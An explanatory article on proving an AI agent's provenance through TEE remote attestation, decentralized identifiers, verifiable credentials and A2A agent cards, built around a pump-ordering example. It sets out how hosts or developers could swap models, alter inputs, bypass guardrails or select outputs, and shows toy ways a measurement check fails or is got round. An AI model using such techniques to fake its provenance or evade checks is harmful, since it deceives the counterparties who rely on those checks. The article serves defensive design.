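# Verifying where an AI agent comes from: hardware attestation, decentralized identifiers and agent cards

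## Why is it hard to know which AI agent you are dealing with?

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to work through a task in steps, calling other software to search, send messages, pay bills or place orders. Agent provenance means the checkable facts about the program's origin: its publisher, code, model, configuration and the machine it runs on. Someone who deals with an agent over a network sees only its messages, not these facts. Engineers have tried to provide the missing information by combining two existing techniques, trusted execution environments (TEEs) and decentralized identifiers. TEEs are parts of a processor, or whole virtual machines, that the hardware shields from the machine's own operator and that can produce signed evidence of the software inside them. Decentralized identifiers are lasting names that lead to a list of public keys, and an "agent card"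 can accompany them to describe what the agent does.

According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), only 21.9% of organisations give their agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, the passwords that programs use with one another. When several agents use the same key, the key alone cannot show which of them sent a request.

### What an agent consists of

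*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a language model, called the core, paired with a set of tools it may use. Given the transcript h, which is all the text so far, the core produces the next text y and a set of tool calls T, each naming a tool and its input. The paper writes this as Core(h) = (y, T). The surrounding program carries out the calls, adds the results to the transcript and runs the core again, until the task ends.

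Besides its model, a working agent has a system prompt (standing instructions that set its role and limits), keys for accessing accounts and signing messages, and sometimes a memory of notes from earlier sessions. All of these can change while the model stays the same. Otsuka and colleagues trace most identity-related weaknesses to these parts, since an attacker can slip in new instructions or steal a credential without touching the model. Copying also makes agents hard to identify, because they have nothing like a fingerprint to tell one from another. Anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers that training produced) can run many copies of it, and one configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous instances.

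A stranger cannot reliably recognise an agent by how it behaves, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. An odd reply is therefore weak evidence that someone has swapped the model. Many developers publish a model card, which describes a model's training data, intended use and test results, but the card provides no cryptographic guarantee that the model answering is the one it describes.

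The parts may also sit in different places. Grigor and colleagues observe that many deployed agents use a model rented from another company over the network and run only fairly light connecting code on their own machines. That code is then often the easiest part to attack.

### Who stands around it

Suppose a company that sells industrial pumps has an agent to take its orders. The agent receives a message from the agent of a manufacturer the company has never dealt with, ordering 400 pumps with payment 30 days after delivery. According to the message, the manufacturer's agent runs an unmodified release of a published purchasing program that blocks any order above a limit set by the manufacturer's finance department. The pump company's agent has to accept or refuse the order.

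Several parties are involved in that message. The developer is the software firm that wrote the purchasing program. The owner is the manufacturer the agent buys for. An agent is not a legal person, so a person or firm must owe any debt. The user is the clerk who typed the request for pumps. The host is whoever controls the machine the agent runs on, and so could alter the agent or send messages in its name. On a rented cloud machine, both the cloud company and the customer renting it may be hosts. The counterparty is the supplier. One firm can fill several of these roles, and it is hard for an outsider to tell which.

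Each party can influence what the agent does. The user gives it requests, and the owner sets its limits and can cancel its keys. The counterparty can influence it through prompt injection, in which the model treats text in a reply as an instruction. The developer decides what the program contains, and may misdescribe it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) considers a developer who claims to run a public guardrail, meaning software that screens an agent's outputs and intermediate steps, but who, through negligence or malice, returns answers that bypassed the guardrail or passed through an altered version. The spending limit in the pump order is a claim of this kind. Demanding to see the whole program would not help much, because the rest of the agent may be the developer's trade secret, and publishing a program does not prove that it is the one running.

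The host has the widest powers. Grigor and colleagues treat it as the main adversary and assume it will do anything short of breaking standard cryptography or corrupting the outside services the agent calls. It can replace the advertised model with a cheaper one. It can tamper with what the agent reads, so that a supplier's price of 90 reaches the model as 60. It can change the agent's order from 40 pumps to 400 before sending it, or write the whole order itself. It can also run the agent ten times and send only the answer it likes. This is hard to detect because the chosen answer is genuine and would pass a proper check, and the supplier has no evidence of the other nine.

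Users could avoid an untrusted host by running their agents at home, though most prefer the convenience of a provider. If an agent arbitrates a dispute or manages a shared fund, running it at home doesn't solve the problem, because the rest of the group would have to trust whichever member hosted it.

### What a signature proves

The usual defences against forgery online rest on three pieces of cryptography.

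A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns an input of practically any length into 256 bits. The same input always gives the same result, changing one character gives an unrelated result, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two inputs that share a result. Someone who has a program's hash can therefore check that a copy is identical, but not whether the program is any good.

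A public-key signature uses a pair of matching keys. The holder keeps the private key secret and shares the public key. The holder uses the private key to compute a signature over a message, normally over its hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches that message and that key. If someone alters the message afterwards, the check fails.

A public key is only a number, so somebody has to connect it to a name. An authority does this by signing a certificate, which states, for example, that a certain key belongs to a certain website. A higher authority may have certified that authority's key, and so on up to a root authority whose key the checker already has, typically because it came with the browser or operating system. The checker verifies every signature in this chain, but the result can still be wrong if one of the authorities was careless.

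Suppose the pump order carries a valid signature, and a certificate chain connects the key to the manufacturer's name. The supplier knows that someone able to use the manufacturer's key signed this exact text. That could be the agent, the clerk, a thief or an administrator at the cloud company. An agent that signs orders unattended needs constant access to the private key. Unless something shields the key, whoever controls the host can copy it or feed their own text to the signing program.

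Software publishers also sign their releases, which connects a program to its publisher. But Grigor and colleagues point out that the signature makes this connection before the program runs, and does not guarantee that later outputs come from that program.

In a lot of trade, it hardly matters which agent you are dealing with. If a manufacturer has agreed to pay for any order signed with its key, the supplier can ship the pumps without caring whether a model or a clerk wrote the order. It matters when a message's value depends on how it was produced. A spending limit protects the supplier only if the program applied it. An arbitrator's ruling is useful only if neither side wrote it, and a trading agent's record is poor evidence of its skill if its owner picked the trades.

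### Have hosts impersonated their own agents?

Grigor and colleagues write that developers have impersonated AI agents for financial gain. The only evidence they cite is a 2024 post on X by users named Joyce and Slipstream, which the paper lists as an example of "developer impersonation of AI messages" in the logging system of a project called Raiba AI. No independent account appears to exist, so the claim is best treated as an allegation.

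The paper also states, this time with an "allegedly", that others manipulated outputs to advertise tokens or authorise salary payouts. It cites two more posts on X for this. The listed title of one, by a user called Miya Hedge, suggests that it discusses the risks from adversarial attacks and owner bias rather than reporting an incident. The other concerns a grant from the investor Marc Andreessen to a bot called Truth Terminal, a case that is much better documented.

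Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher in New Zealand, built Truth Terminal on a version of the Llama language model and connected it to X in June 2024. He was open about his role in choosing what it posted. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reports that he said in July that the tweets were the bot's own, but that he first filtered them for "isms and infohazards". In an interview, CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he described selecting among branches of its output. QOSHE's *The AI bot that became a real-life millionaire* (2025), a repost of a BBC feature, reports that the bot cannot post without him and that, if it is about to publish something terrible, he prompts it for more replies and tries to choose the one that best represents its intent.

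Whether he used that position to enrich himself is a separate question. The "salary" probably originated in the bot's plan for Andreessen's money. *A few sentences made top Silicon Valley investors shell out $50,000* (Siwei Guai Guai, 2024) reported that the plan reserved $20,000 to $30,000, partly for emergencies and partly to pay the bot's developer some allowances. Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin. These accounts don't show that Ayrey wrote the line about allowances, though he did review what the bot published.

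The token was a joke cryptocurrency called GOAT. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) reports that neither Ayrey nor the bot created it. According to *Truth Terminal*, an online reconstruction of the events, the bot posted about an invented species, Goatseus Maximus, on the evening of 10 October 2024, and about an hour later a user told it about a new coin of nearly the same name. At 1:16 the next morning Ayrey asked the bot whether it endorsed the coin, and twelve minutes later it did. Asking the question is not the same as forging the answer, but Ayrey also decided which of the bot's answers went out.

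Later that month, a spelling mistake in one of the bot's posts led people to suspect that a person was running the account, and GOAT fell 50% in a day, BeInCrypto reported. According to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*, Ayrey replied that the bot writes all its own tweets, that he injects no messaging into its prompting, and that its spelling gets worse the longer it reads Twitter. He also disclosed that he controlled the bot's wallet and held 1.25 million GOAT himself, then worth about $490,000, none of which he had traded. His explanation of the typo is plausible for a language model, but he had no way to prove it.

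A second suspicion arose from a trade described in Arkham's *Did Someone Bot an AI Bot?* (2024). Two minutes before the bot tweeted about Russell, the dog of Coinbase's chief executive, an unknown trader bought $7,500 of a coin called RUSSELL and made $20,000 within about two hours. The trader could have seen the tweet in advance or just been lucky, and the trade does not show who wrote the tweet.

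None of this establishes that Ayrey forged anything, but he may have been entirely honest and still had no way to prove it. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* argues that even if this bot's operator relays its words faithfully, the bot cannot prove its autonomy as long as a person has to paste them into X. It proposes locking the account's password inside a TEE, where the operator cannot reach it.

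### Six questions in place of one

"Where does this agent come from?" is several questions, and an answer to one can leave the rest open. The public knew who published Truth Terminal and which model it was built on, but its followers fought over who could steer it.

| Question | What the pump supplier wants to know | What can still go wrong after a good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who published it? | Which firm released the purchasing program | The host may have altered the program since |
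| What code is it running? | Whether the spending limit is present and switched on | The code may pass its questions to an inferior model |
| Which model produces its answers? | Whether the advertised model is doing the buying | Different instructions can make the same model act quite differently |
| What machine is it on? | Whether the host can reach into the running program | A well-protected machine can run a dishonest program |
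| Who can steer it? | Who can change its instructions, use its keys or choose among its outputs | The people in control may be known and still act badly |
| What has it done? | Whether it has ordered before, on whose authority, and with what result | A good history may belong to an earlier version |

The supplier needs more or fewer of these depending on the order. If the manufacturer paid for the 400 pumps in advance, the supplier could probably skip all six. If the manufacturer is buying on 30 days' credit, the supplier needs a legal name linked to the key, which a certificate may provide. If the supplier is relying on the spending limit, it needs evidence about the running code that the host could not have faked.

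## How does a processor prove what software it is running?

A host can make its computer send any message, so remote attestation relies on a statement identifying the loaded software, signed with a hardware key that the host is not supposed to be able to access. A remote party, such as the supplier in the pump order, can then compare the statement with the program it expects.

This works only if the program runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE). *Trusted Execution Environment Provisioning (TEEP) Architecture* (Pei, Tschofenig and colleagues) notes that a TEE generally has a device credential that nobody can clone, and that the level of security depends on the underlying technology.

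### Taking the measurement

A measurement is a cryptographic hash of the software and settings loaded into a TEE. Something other than the software has to compute this hash before the software starts, because a running program could report a false one.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a device that starts in layers. Code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader and then starts it. The bootloader does the same for the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel can do the same for an application. No layer can change the record of its own hash, so an altered kernel cannot hide the alteration. Nothing measures the bottom layer, so the checker has to rely on the manufacturer's assurance about it.

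The hashes usually accumulate in a measurement register. Software can add to this register but cannot set it to a value of its choice. If R is the register's current value and d is the hash of the next file, the update rule is

R_new = H(R_old ‖ d),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. The final value therefore depends on every file and on the order in which they loaded.

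Intel TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine, has several 48-byte measurement fields. According to Phala, a company that rents out TEE machines, one field covers Intel's own TDX module, another covers the virtual machine's initial memory and configuration, and a third covers its virtual hardware. On the virtual machines of Secret Network, a blockchain project, a further field covers the root file system and the file that defines which containers (packaged programs) to run. A spending limit shows up in the measurement only if the developer put it in one of the files these fields cover.

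### Turning it into a quote

A quote is the signed statement that contains the measurement. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* and the documentation from enclaive, a vendor of confidential computing software, describe how a TDX machine produces a quote. For the pump order, the steps are as follows.

1. The supplier generates an unpredictable random number for this one check (a nonce) and sends it to the manufacturer's agent.
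2. Software inside the virtual machine places the nonce in the report data, a 64-byte field that it may fill as it likes.
3. The hardware produces a report that combines the report data with the measurements.
4. The report goes to the quoting enclave, a small Intel program that runs in a TEE of its own on the same server. It confirms that the report came from that server and signs it, which makes it a quote.
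5. The supplier checks the signature and follows the certificate chain up to Intel's root key. Intel issues the server's certificate after the operator registers the machine and Intel recognises its processors as genuine.
6. The supplier compares the measurements with its reference values, which are the measurements it expects, and checks that the report data contains its nonce.

The host carries most of these messages and can block any of them. If it does, the supplier gets no proof and can refuse the order. The host cannot produce a valid quote without the signing key. According to Intel, a TDX virtual machine has to trust the processor, the TDX module, the quoting enclave and some Intel-signed startup code, but not the host's operating system, the BIOS or the administrator.

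A quote shows that software with a certain measurement put certain bytes in the report data field. If those bytes include the hash of a public key, and the measured program creates its keys inside the TEE and never releases them, then anything signed with the matching private key came from that program. Secret Network puts the fingerprint of the machine's web certificate in this field, so a visitor can confirm that the encrypted connection ends inside the attested machine. The field can also tie a quote to an agent's lasting identifier. However, the hardware signs the report data without checking whether it is true.

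### What happens when one file changes

Real hashes are too long to follow by hand, so suppose that every hash is a number from 0 to 99 and that the register follows the toy rule R_new = (7 × R_old + d) mod 100, where d is the new hash and "mod 100" means keeping the last two digits. The register starts at 0. The purchasing agent's machine loads its firmware, its operating system and a settings file with a spending limit of €5,000.

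| File loaded | Its hash | Calculation | Register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 42 | 7 × 0 + 42 = 42 | 42 |
| Operating system | 17 | 7 × 42 + 17 = 311 | 11 |
| Settings, limit €5,000 | 85 | 7 × 11 + 85 = 162 | 62 |

The supplier does the same calculation from the published release and records 62 as its reference value. Suppose the host then raises the limit to €500,000. The edited settings file has a different hash, say 30, so the last step becomes 7 × 11 + 30 = 107, which leaves 7 in the register. The quote has a valid signature and the right nonce, but it contains 7 where the supplier expects 62, so the check fails.

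The supplier can't tell from the number 7 which file changed, so it needs a log of the individual hashes. The host can send this log unsigned, because the supplier can redo the sums and check whether they produce the signed value.

The host could also try to get its order accepted by changing the 7 in the quote to 62, but then the signature would no longer match. If it sends a quote from last week, when the limit was still in place, the nonce is wrong. In the toy version, it could succeed by loading one more file with a hash of 13, since 7 × 7 + 13 = 62. A real hash function prevents this because nobody knows a feasible way to find a file that brings the register back to a chosen value.

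A more practical way to get around the check is to leave all three files unchanged. If the purchasing program fetches its spending limit from the host's server after it starts, the host can set any limit and the register will still hold 62. Someone has to read the program to notice that it does this.

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, ran a similar test on a software imitation of a TPM, a security chip that holds measurement registers. He replaced the digest representing the agent's model with a different one. The signature remained valid, but the registers no longer matched the reference. When he replayed an old quote against a new nonce, the freshness check failed. Because the chip was an imitation, the experiment tests the logic of the procedure, not how well hardware resists attack.

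### Who does the checking

In the example, the supplier does all the checking itself. A pump company may prefer to leave this to a specialist, since every chip maker has its own quote format and certificates. RFC 9334, the architecture by Birkholz and colleagues, gives each party and message a name. They wrote it for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards.

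| Term | Meaning | In the pump order |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The system that produces evidence about itself | The TEE running the purchasing agent |
| Evidence | The claims for someone else to judge | The quote |
| Endorsement | A signed assurance that the attester can measure and sign reliably | The chip maker's certificate |
| Reference value | What the evidence should contain | The measurement of the published release |
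| Verifier | The party that judges the evidence | A checking service |
| Attestation result | The verifier's signed conclusion | "Matches the release, patches current" |
| Relying party | The party that acts on the result | The pump supplier |

The messages can take two routes. In the "passport model", the agent sends its quote to a verifier, receives a signed result and shows it to any supplier that asks. In the "background-check model", the agent sends the quote to the supplier, which forwards it to a verifier and waits for the answer. The passport model saves work when an agent deals with many suppliers, but each supplier has to trust the verifier that signed the result. The background-check model lets the supplier pick its own verifier, but the supplier may see details of the manufacturer's system that the manufacturer would rather keep private. A supplier can also be its own verifier,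 as in the worked example.

A good attestation result is not enough to authorise a transaction. Birkholz and colleagues compare this to a company network, which should admit the company's own laptops and not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. Anyone can rent a genuine Intel server and run the published purchasing program on it, so the supplier could receive a valid attestation quote without knowing who will pay for the pumps.

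For the messages themselves there is a common format, the Entity Attestation Token or EAT. Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues (2025), in *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, also published as RFC 9711, define it as a signed set of named claims in either JSON, a widely used text format, or CBOR, its compact binary counterpart. The same format works for evidence and for results. After the failed check above, a verifier might send the supplier a token with these contents:

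```
{
  "eat_nonce": "hV3q0Zk8tN1xRw7u",
  "dbgstat": "disabled-since-boot",
  "measres": [["purchasing-agent",
               [["firmware", "success"],
                ["operating-system", "success"],
                ["settings", "fail"]]]]
}
```

The first line contains the nonce, which must have at least 64 bits of randomness. The second shows that nobody has been able to use the machine's debugging tools, which can let an operator inspect or change a running program, since it started. The "measres" claim records whether each comparison with a reference value succeeded, failed or did not run, or whether the measurement was missing.

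The standard makes no claim mandatory, and Lundblade and colleagues set no rules for how a verifier should reach its conclusions, so a relying party has to find out what each verifier checks. Separate documents define formats for particular chips. One is IETF's *TDX EAT profile* (2024), a draft that assigns names to the TDX measurements.

### How old is the evidence?

A quote's signature remains valid long after the machine has changed, so the checker needs a way to tell when the hardware signed it. Birkholz and colleagues describe three methods.

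Timestamps are the simplest way to show that evidence is recent. The attester includes the time in its signed evidence, and the checker rejects anything too old. This requires a clock that the host can't change, but many TEEs have to use a clock outside their protection.

Nonces avoid the need for a clock in the TEE. If the quote contains the number the supplier has just sent, the hardware must have signed the quote after that number was sent. Each check requires an extra exchange of messages and a new quote, and the supplier has to remember which nonces it has sent.

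With epoch identifiers, a separate service regularly sends a new identifier to everyone involved. The attester includes the latest one in its evidence, and checkers accept only the most recent few. One quote can then serve thousands of counterparties, but everyone has to rely on the distributor, and an old quote remains usable until its epoch ends. A nonce is the obvious choice for a single order of 400 pumps on credit.

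A fresh signature can cover old measurements. A machine that started in March can answer a nonce in December with hashes it took in March. If an attacker used a bug to take over the running program in June, without loading any new measured file, the hashes would not change. The quote establishes what the machine loaded, but the supplier has to infer from the quality of the code that it is still behaving as written.

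### Five platforms compared

Attestation hardware differs in how much it protects. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) surveys the main designs as they apply to AI agents. The table covers four of these designs, plus AWS Nitro, Amazon's system for isolating programs in its cloud.

| Platform | What it protects | What it measures | Whose key signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | A selected part of a program, in an "enclave" | The enclave's initial code and data | The quoting enclave's, certified through Intel |
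| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | The TDX module, the machine's initial contents and later startup stages | The quoting enclave's, certified through Intel |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | The machine's initial contents | The processor's, certified by AMD |
| AWS Nitro | A separate virtual machine, without memory encryption | The image from which it starts | Amazon's |
| NVIDIA H100 | Data and computation on a graphics processor | The processor's firmware and settings | The graphics processor's, certified by NVIDIA |

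SGX requires trusting the least code, but a developer has to decide which parts of the agent go into the enclave. TDX and SEV-SNP can protect an existing agent together with its operating system, but a flaw anywhere in that operating system may expose the agent.

TDX and SEV-SNP also differ in what they measure after startup begins. TDX has registers where software can add a measurement of each stage as it loads. SEV-SNP's basic measurement covers only the virtual machine's initial contents, which are often little more than firmware. Developers therefore put the hashes of later files into that firmware, or add a virtual TPM to record them.

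Nitro requires trust in Amazon. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, argues that Nitro is not a hardware TEE, because it lacks memory encryption and offers no defence against an Amazon insider with physical access. A Nitro attestation is easy to check, since it is a single document with one chain of signatures leading to Amazon. For the pump supplier, that document would be good evidence even if the manufacturer renting the machine were dishonest, but not if Amazon were.

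An agent that runs its own large language model will usually need a graphics processor, which the main processor's quote does not cover. The H100 produces separate evidence, so the checker needs to know that both sets come from the same system. Otherwise the host could pair a good quote from one machine with a graphics processor in another. Secret Network links the two by including the nonce of the graphics processor's quote in the main quote's report data. EAT allows one signed token inside another for the same purpose. Neither method alone identifies the model, whose weights someone would have to measure separately.

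On all of these platforms, the reliability of the proof depends on how well the signing key is protected. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the risk begins in the factory, where a manufacturer that creates keys outside the chip must guard them until it copies them in. Keys can also leak later. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers extracted some from Intel's system.

### From a hash back to source code

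A measurement is a string of digits that doesn't show what a program does. To confirm that the purchasing program enforces a spending limit, the supplier needs to link the measurement to source code that someone has reviewed.

A reproducible build connects the measurement to the source code. The developer publishes the code with exact build instructions, and anyone who follows them gets the same file, bit for bit. The supplier, or a reviewer it trusts, can then compute the expected measurement independently. Ordinary builds often produce different files for trivial reasons, such as an embedded timestamp or a different compiler version. Any such difference gives an unrelated hash, so the reviewer can't tell from the hash whether the difference is harmless or malicious.

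Without a reproducible build, the supplier has to take the reference value from the publisher. The supplier can still confirm that the machine runs the file the publisher approved, which protects it from a host that tampers with the program. But it can't check whether that file was built from the published source, so it has no protection from a dishonest publisher or from someone who broke into the publisher's build system.

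The same problem affects the layers below the agent. Intel publishes source code and reproducible-build instructions for the program that loads the TDX module. But the large cloud companies add their own firmware and other software, which is much harder to check, according to the Ritual employee's essay.

Google publishes the firmware files for its confidential virtual machines and signs their measurements, so a customer can confirm that a machine runs the firmware Google intended. But Google does not publish the source code, and it builds the firmware with private tools from its own variant of an open-source project. Outsiders have to reverse-engineer the firmware to learn what it does. The signature still has some value, because Google would have to sign a second measurement to give one customer different firmware, and the customer could keep that signed measurement as evidence.

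The essay also identifies a gap in how Google's system handles ACPI tables, which describe the hardware to the operating system. The host supplies these tables when a virtual machine starts, and they can contain small programs that the kernel runs with access to all of the machine's memory. An attack called BadAML, presented at a security conference in 2025, uses these programs to get into memory that the TEE is supposed to protect, and the company Edgeless Systems reproduced it on an AMD SEV-SNP machine. Google publishes no signed reference values for its tables, so a customer has nothing official to compare them with. The essay concludes that Google could insert a back door this way even if it opened its firmware to inspection, but it gives no example of Google doing so.

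Microsoft's Azure places a layer called a paravisor between the hardware and the customer's operating system. The main TDX measurement covers this layer and not the customer's software. The paravisor runs a virtual TPM, which records what the customer's system loads. Anyone checking the customer's system therefore has to trust the paravisor's record. Microsoft has published source code for the paravisor, but according to the essay there is no reproducible build that would let an outsider match it to the running version.

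A supplier that checks a quote from one of these clouds is therefore relying on the cloud company as well as the chip maker. The supplier may accept that, because its main worry is the manufacturer and Google has little reason to help a customer buy pumps on false pretences. The gap is much more serious for a fund whose members worry about the cloud company itself.

### Is the machine up to date?

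Even the right program on a genuine chip can be vulnerable if the chip's own software has a known flaw. Intel calls all the components that the chip's security depends on the trusted computing base, or TCB. Most of these can be updated, including the firmware and the microcode (the processor's internal instructions), but the circuits cannot. When Intel fixes a flaw, it normally raises the patch level it expects, a process it calls TCB recovery and aims to carry out twice a year.

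A quote includes the machine's patch level, and the verifier compares it with data that Intel signs. Intel's *Platform TCB* lists the possible results. "UpToDate" means the machine has the latest patches and no known security advisory applies. "OutOfDate" means some patches are missing. "ConfigurationNeeded" means the patches are in place but the operator has to change a hardware setting, and "SWHardeningNeeded" means the software inside the TEE must change to avoid a remaining flaw. The supplier can't tell from that last status alone whether the developer has made the change.

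A strict checker would accept only "UpToDate". Intel warns that this can interrupt legitimate services, because a cloud company needs time to patch all its machines after a recovery, and some fixes require new firmware and a restart. Many checkers will therefore allow a grace period. In one of Intel's sample policies, a machine without the latest patches still passes if its patch level is less than seven months old.

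Some of the delay is built into Intel's own service. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, a verifier that requests the "early" data gets the new requirements on the day Intel discloses the flaws, while one that uses the default gets them 12 months later. Intel disclosed a set of TDX flaws on 10 February 2026, so the default data will not reflect them until 10 February 2027. In December 2026, a verifier using the early data can therefore report a machine without those fixes as "OutOfDate", while one using the default reports it as "UpToDate" from the same quote.

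The data also expires 30 days after download under Intel's current limit, and the verifier then has to fetch a new copy. This does not remove the 12-month delay, because the default service supplies the older requirements again. A supplier that wants to know about recent flaws has to ask its verifier which data it uses, as well as whether the machine passed.

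## What do a decentralized identifier and an agent card say, and who vouches for them?

To identify the firm that will pay for the 400 pumps, the supplier can use the buyer's decentralized identifier (DID) together with a verifiable credential, which is a statement about the DID's holder signed by someone the supplier trusts. Attestation does not provide this information. The agent card is usually the operator's own description of the agent.

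### From an identifier to a key

A DID has three parts separated by colons: the letters "did", the name of a method, and a string whose form depends on the method. The purchasing agent's DID might be `did:web:manufacturer.example:purchasing`. The method determines how a checker looks up the DID (a step called resolution) and who can change the result.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes many of the web's standards, adopted decentralized identifiers (DIDs) as a standard in 2022. W3C (2022) gives DIDs four founding properties: they need no central issuer, they don't depend on any organisation staying in operation, their holders can prove control of them cryptographically, and others can discover their metadata. In practice, some DID methods fall short on the first two. A new version of the standard has reached Candidate Recommendation, the stage at which W3C invites developers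 to test it, according to Biometric Update's *W3C releases updated decentralized identifiers spec for comment*.

Resolving a DID returns a DID document. The purchasing agent's might look like this, with the key shortened:

```
{
  "@context": ["https://www.w3.org/ns/did/v1",
               "https://w3id.org/security/multikey/v1"],
  "id": "did:web:manufacturer.example:purchasing",
  "verificationMethod": [{
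    "id": "did:web:manufacturer.example:purchasing#orders",
    "type": "Multikey",
    "controller": "did:web:manufacturer.example:purchasing",
    "publicKeyMultibase": "z6MkqRE..."
  }],
  "authentication": ["did:web:manufacturer.example:purchasing#orders"],
  "assertionMethod": ["did:web:manufacturer.example:purchasing#orders"],
  "service": [{
    "id": "did:web:manufacturer.example:purchasing#a2a",
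    "type": "AgentMessaging",
    "serviceEndpoint": "https://agents.manufacturer.example/a2a/v1"
  }]
}
```

Each entry under "verificationMethod" is a public key with a name. The lists below it show what each key is for. A key under "authentication" is for proving control of the DID, and one under "assertionMethod" is for signing statements, such as credentials about other agents. The "service" entry gives an address for reaching the agent.

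To check that the agent holds the DID, the supplier sends it a nonce to sign, then verifies the signature with the "authentication" key from the DID document. A valid signature shows that whoever answered can use the matching private key, but that may still be the host rather than the agent.

### Whom the supplier has to trust

With the did:key method, the identifier is the public key in an encoded form. The supplier doesn't have to look the key up, so nobody can tamper with the lookup, and the supplier only has to trust the cryptography. But the key can never change, so if someone steals the matching private key, the manufacturer has to abandon the identifier and tell every supplier about the new one.

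The did:web method puts the document on a website. The DID above leads to the file `https://manufacturer.example/purchasing/did.json`, which the manufacturer can edit to replace a key. The W3C Credentials Community Group's *Web DID Method Specification* explains that finding the website depends on the domain name system (DNS), which translates domain names into network addresses. Someone who hijacks the manufacturer's DNS entry can direct visitors to another server, obtain a web certificate for the domain and publish a document with a different key. The supplier would then accept the attacker's signatures as the manufacturer's. Breaking into the web server has the same effect.

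Trust over IP, an industry group that works on digital identity, calls did:web "fundamentally flawed" for these reasons in *DID WebS Method Task Force*. The group's alternative, did:webs, adds to the web address a string derived from the holder's own keys. Trust over IP's *Announcing Public Review of the did:webs Method Specification* (2023) says the string's security does not depend on the DNS or the web server, and the same string can appear in addresses on several servers. An attacker who takes over the domain still can't substitute a key, because it wouldn't match the string. But the attacker could publish a new DID at the same domain, so the supplier needs to get the full identifier from a reliable source, such as a signed contract. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *The did:webvh DID Method* describes another successor to did:web, which adds a checkable history of changes to the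 document.

Other methods record the keys on a ledger, a shared database that many parties can read and no single user can secretly change. The supplier has to trust the ledger's operators or, on a public blockchain, the rules its participants use to agree on new entries. It also has to trust the software that reads the ledger for it.

| Method | Where the key is | What the supplier has to trust | Can the holder replace the key? |
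|---|---|---|---|
| did:key | In the identifier | The cryptography | No |
| did:web | On a website | The DNS, the web server and the web's certificate authorities | Yes, by editing a file |
| Ledger-based | In a shared database | The ledger and the software that reads it | Yes, with a signed update |

### Why a name is not enough

A fraudster can create thousands of did:key identifiers in a minute at no cost, and each will pass the signature check. Controlling a DID is therefore no evidence that its holder pays its bills or runs good software.

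Verifiable credentials are meant to supply that evidence. An issuer signs a set of claims about a DID, the holder keeps the credential and shows it when needed, and a verifier checks it. Suppose a credit insurer issues the manufacturer's agent a credential stating that its DID belongs to a certain registered company, whose orders the insurer covers up to €200,000. The agent puts the credential in a signed message known as a verifiable presentation, together with the supplier's nonce. The supplier then takes these steps:

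1. It resolves the agent's DID, checks the signature on the presentation and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
2. It checks that the credential's issuer is on its own list of trusted issuers.
3. It resolves the issuer's DID and checks the signature on the credential.
4. It confirms that the credential is about the DID presenting it, since the agent could have copied someone else's.
5. It checks that the credential has not expired. If the issuer can withdraw credentials early, it checks for that too.

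The issuer takes no part in these steps, so the insurer need not learn which suppliers the manufacturer is approaching.

Cryptography can't determine whom the supplier should put on the list in step 2. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) leaves open how to identify trustworthy issuers and what legal framework would let others rely on them. It suggests adapting eIDAS, the EU regulation under which authorities supervise such issuers and publish lists of them, though eIDAS covers people and legal entities, not agents. According to Trust over IP's *High Assurance Verifiable Identifiers (HAVID) Bridging Specification*, there is also no widely adopted way to prove that a DID, a web certificate and a domain name belong to the same party. The specification proposes that each should refer to the others in a way that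 outsiders can check.

A credential's value depends on its subject as well as its issuer. The insurer's credential protects the supplier's money even if the purchasing program works badly. It doesn't help a supplier that relies on the program's spending limit. That supplier would need a credential from an issuer that had examined the software.

### What an agent card contains

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a common format that agents from different vendors use to send each other tasks. Google started it and later handed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. According to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026), more than 100 technology companies support the project, which released its first stable version, 1.0, in March 2026.

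The A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires every agent that receives tasks to make an agent card available. A client can look for the card at a fixed "well-known" address, `/.well-known/agent-card.json` on the agent's domain, find it in a catalogue, or have its address configured in advance. An agent that only sends tasks needs no card, so the manufacturer's agent could place its order without one. It needs a card if it also receives messages, for example when the supplier's agent wants to rearrange a delivery. Its card might look like this, with the signature shortened:

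```
{
  "name": "Purchasing Agent",
  "description": "Orders industrial parts within a set spending limit.",
  "version": "3.2.0",
  "provider": {
    "organization": "Example Manufacturing Ltd",
    "url": "https://manufacturer.example"
  },
  "supportedInterfaces": [{
    "url": "https://agents.manufacturer.example/a2a/v1",
    "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
    "protocolVersion": "1.0"
  }],
  "capabilities": { "extendedAgentCard": true },
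  "securitySchemes": {
    "token": { "httpAuthSecurityScheme": { "scheme": "Bearer" } }
  },
  "defaultInputModes": ["application/json"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json"],
  "skills": [{
    "id": "delivery-dates",
    "name": "Delivery dates",
    "description": "Agrees new delivery dates for open orders.",
    "tags": ["orders", "delivery"]
  }],
  "signatures": [{
    "protected": "eyJhbGciOiJFUzI1NiIs...",
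    "signature": "QFdkNLNs..."
  }]
}
```

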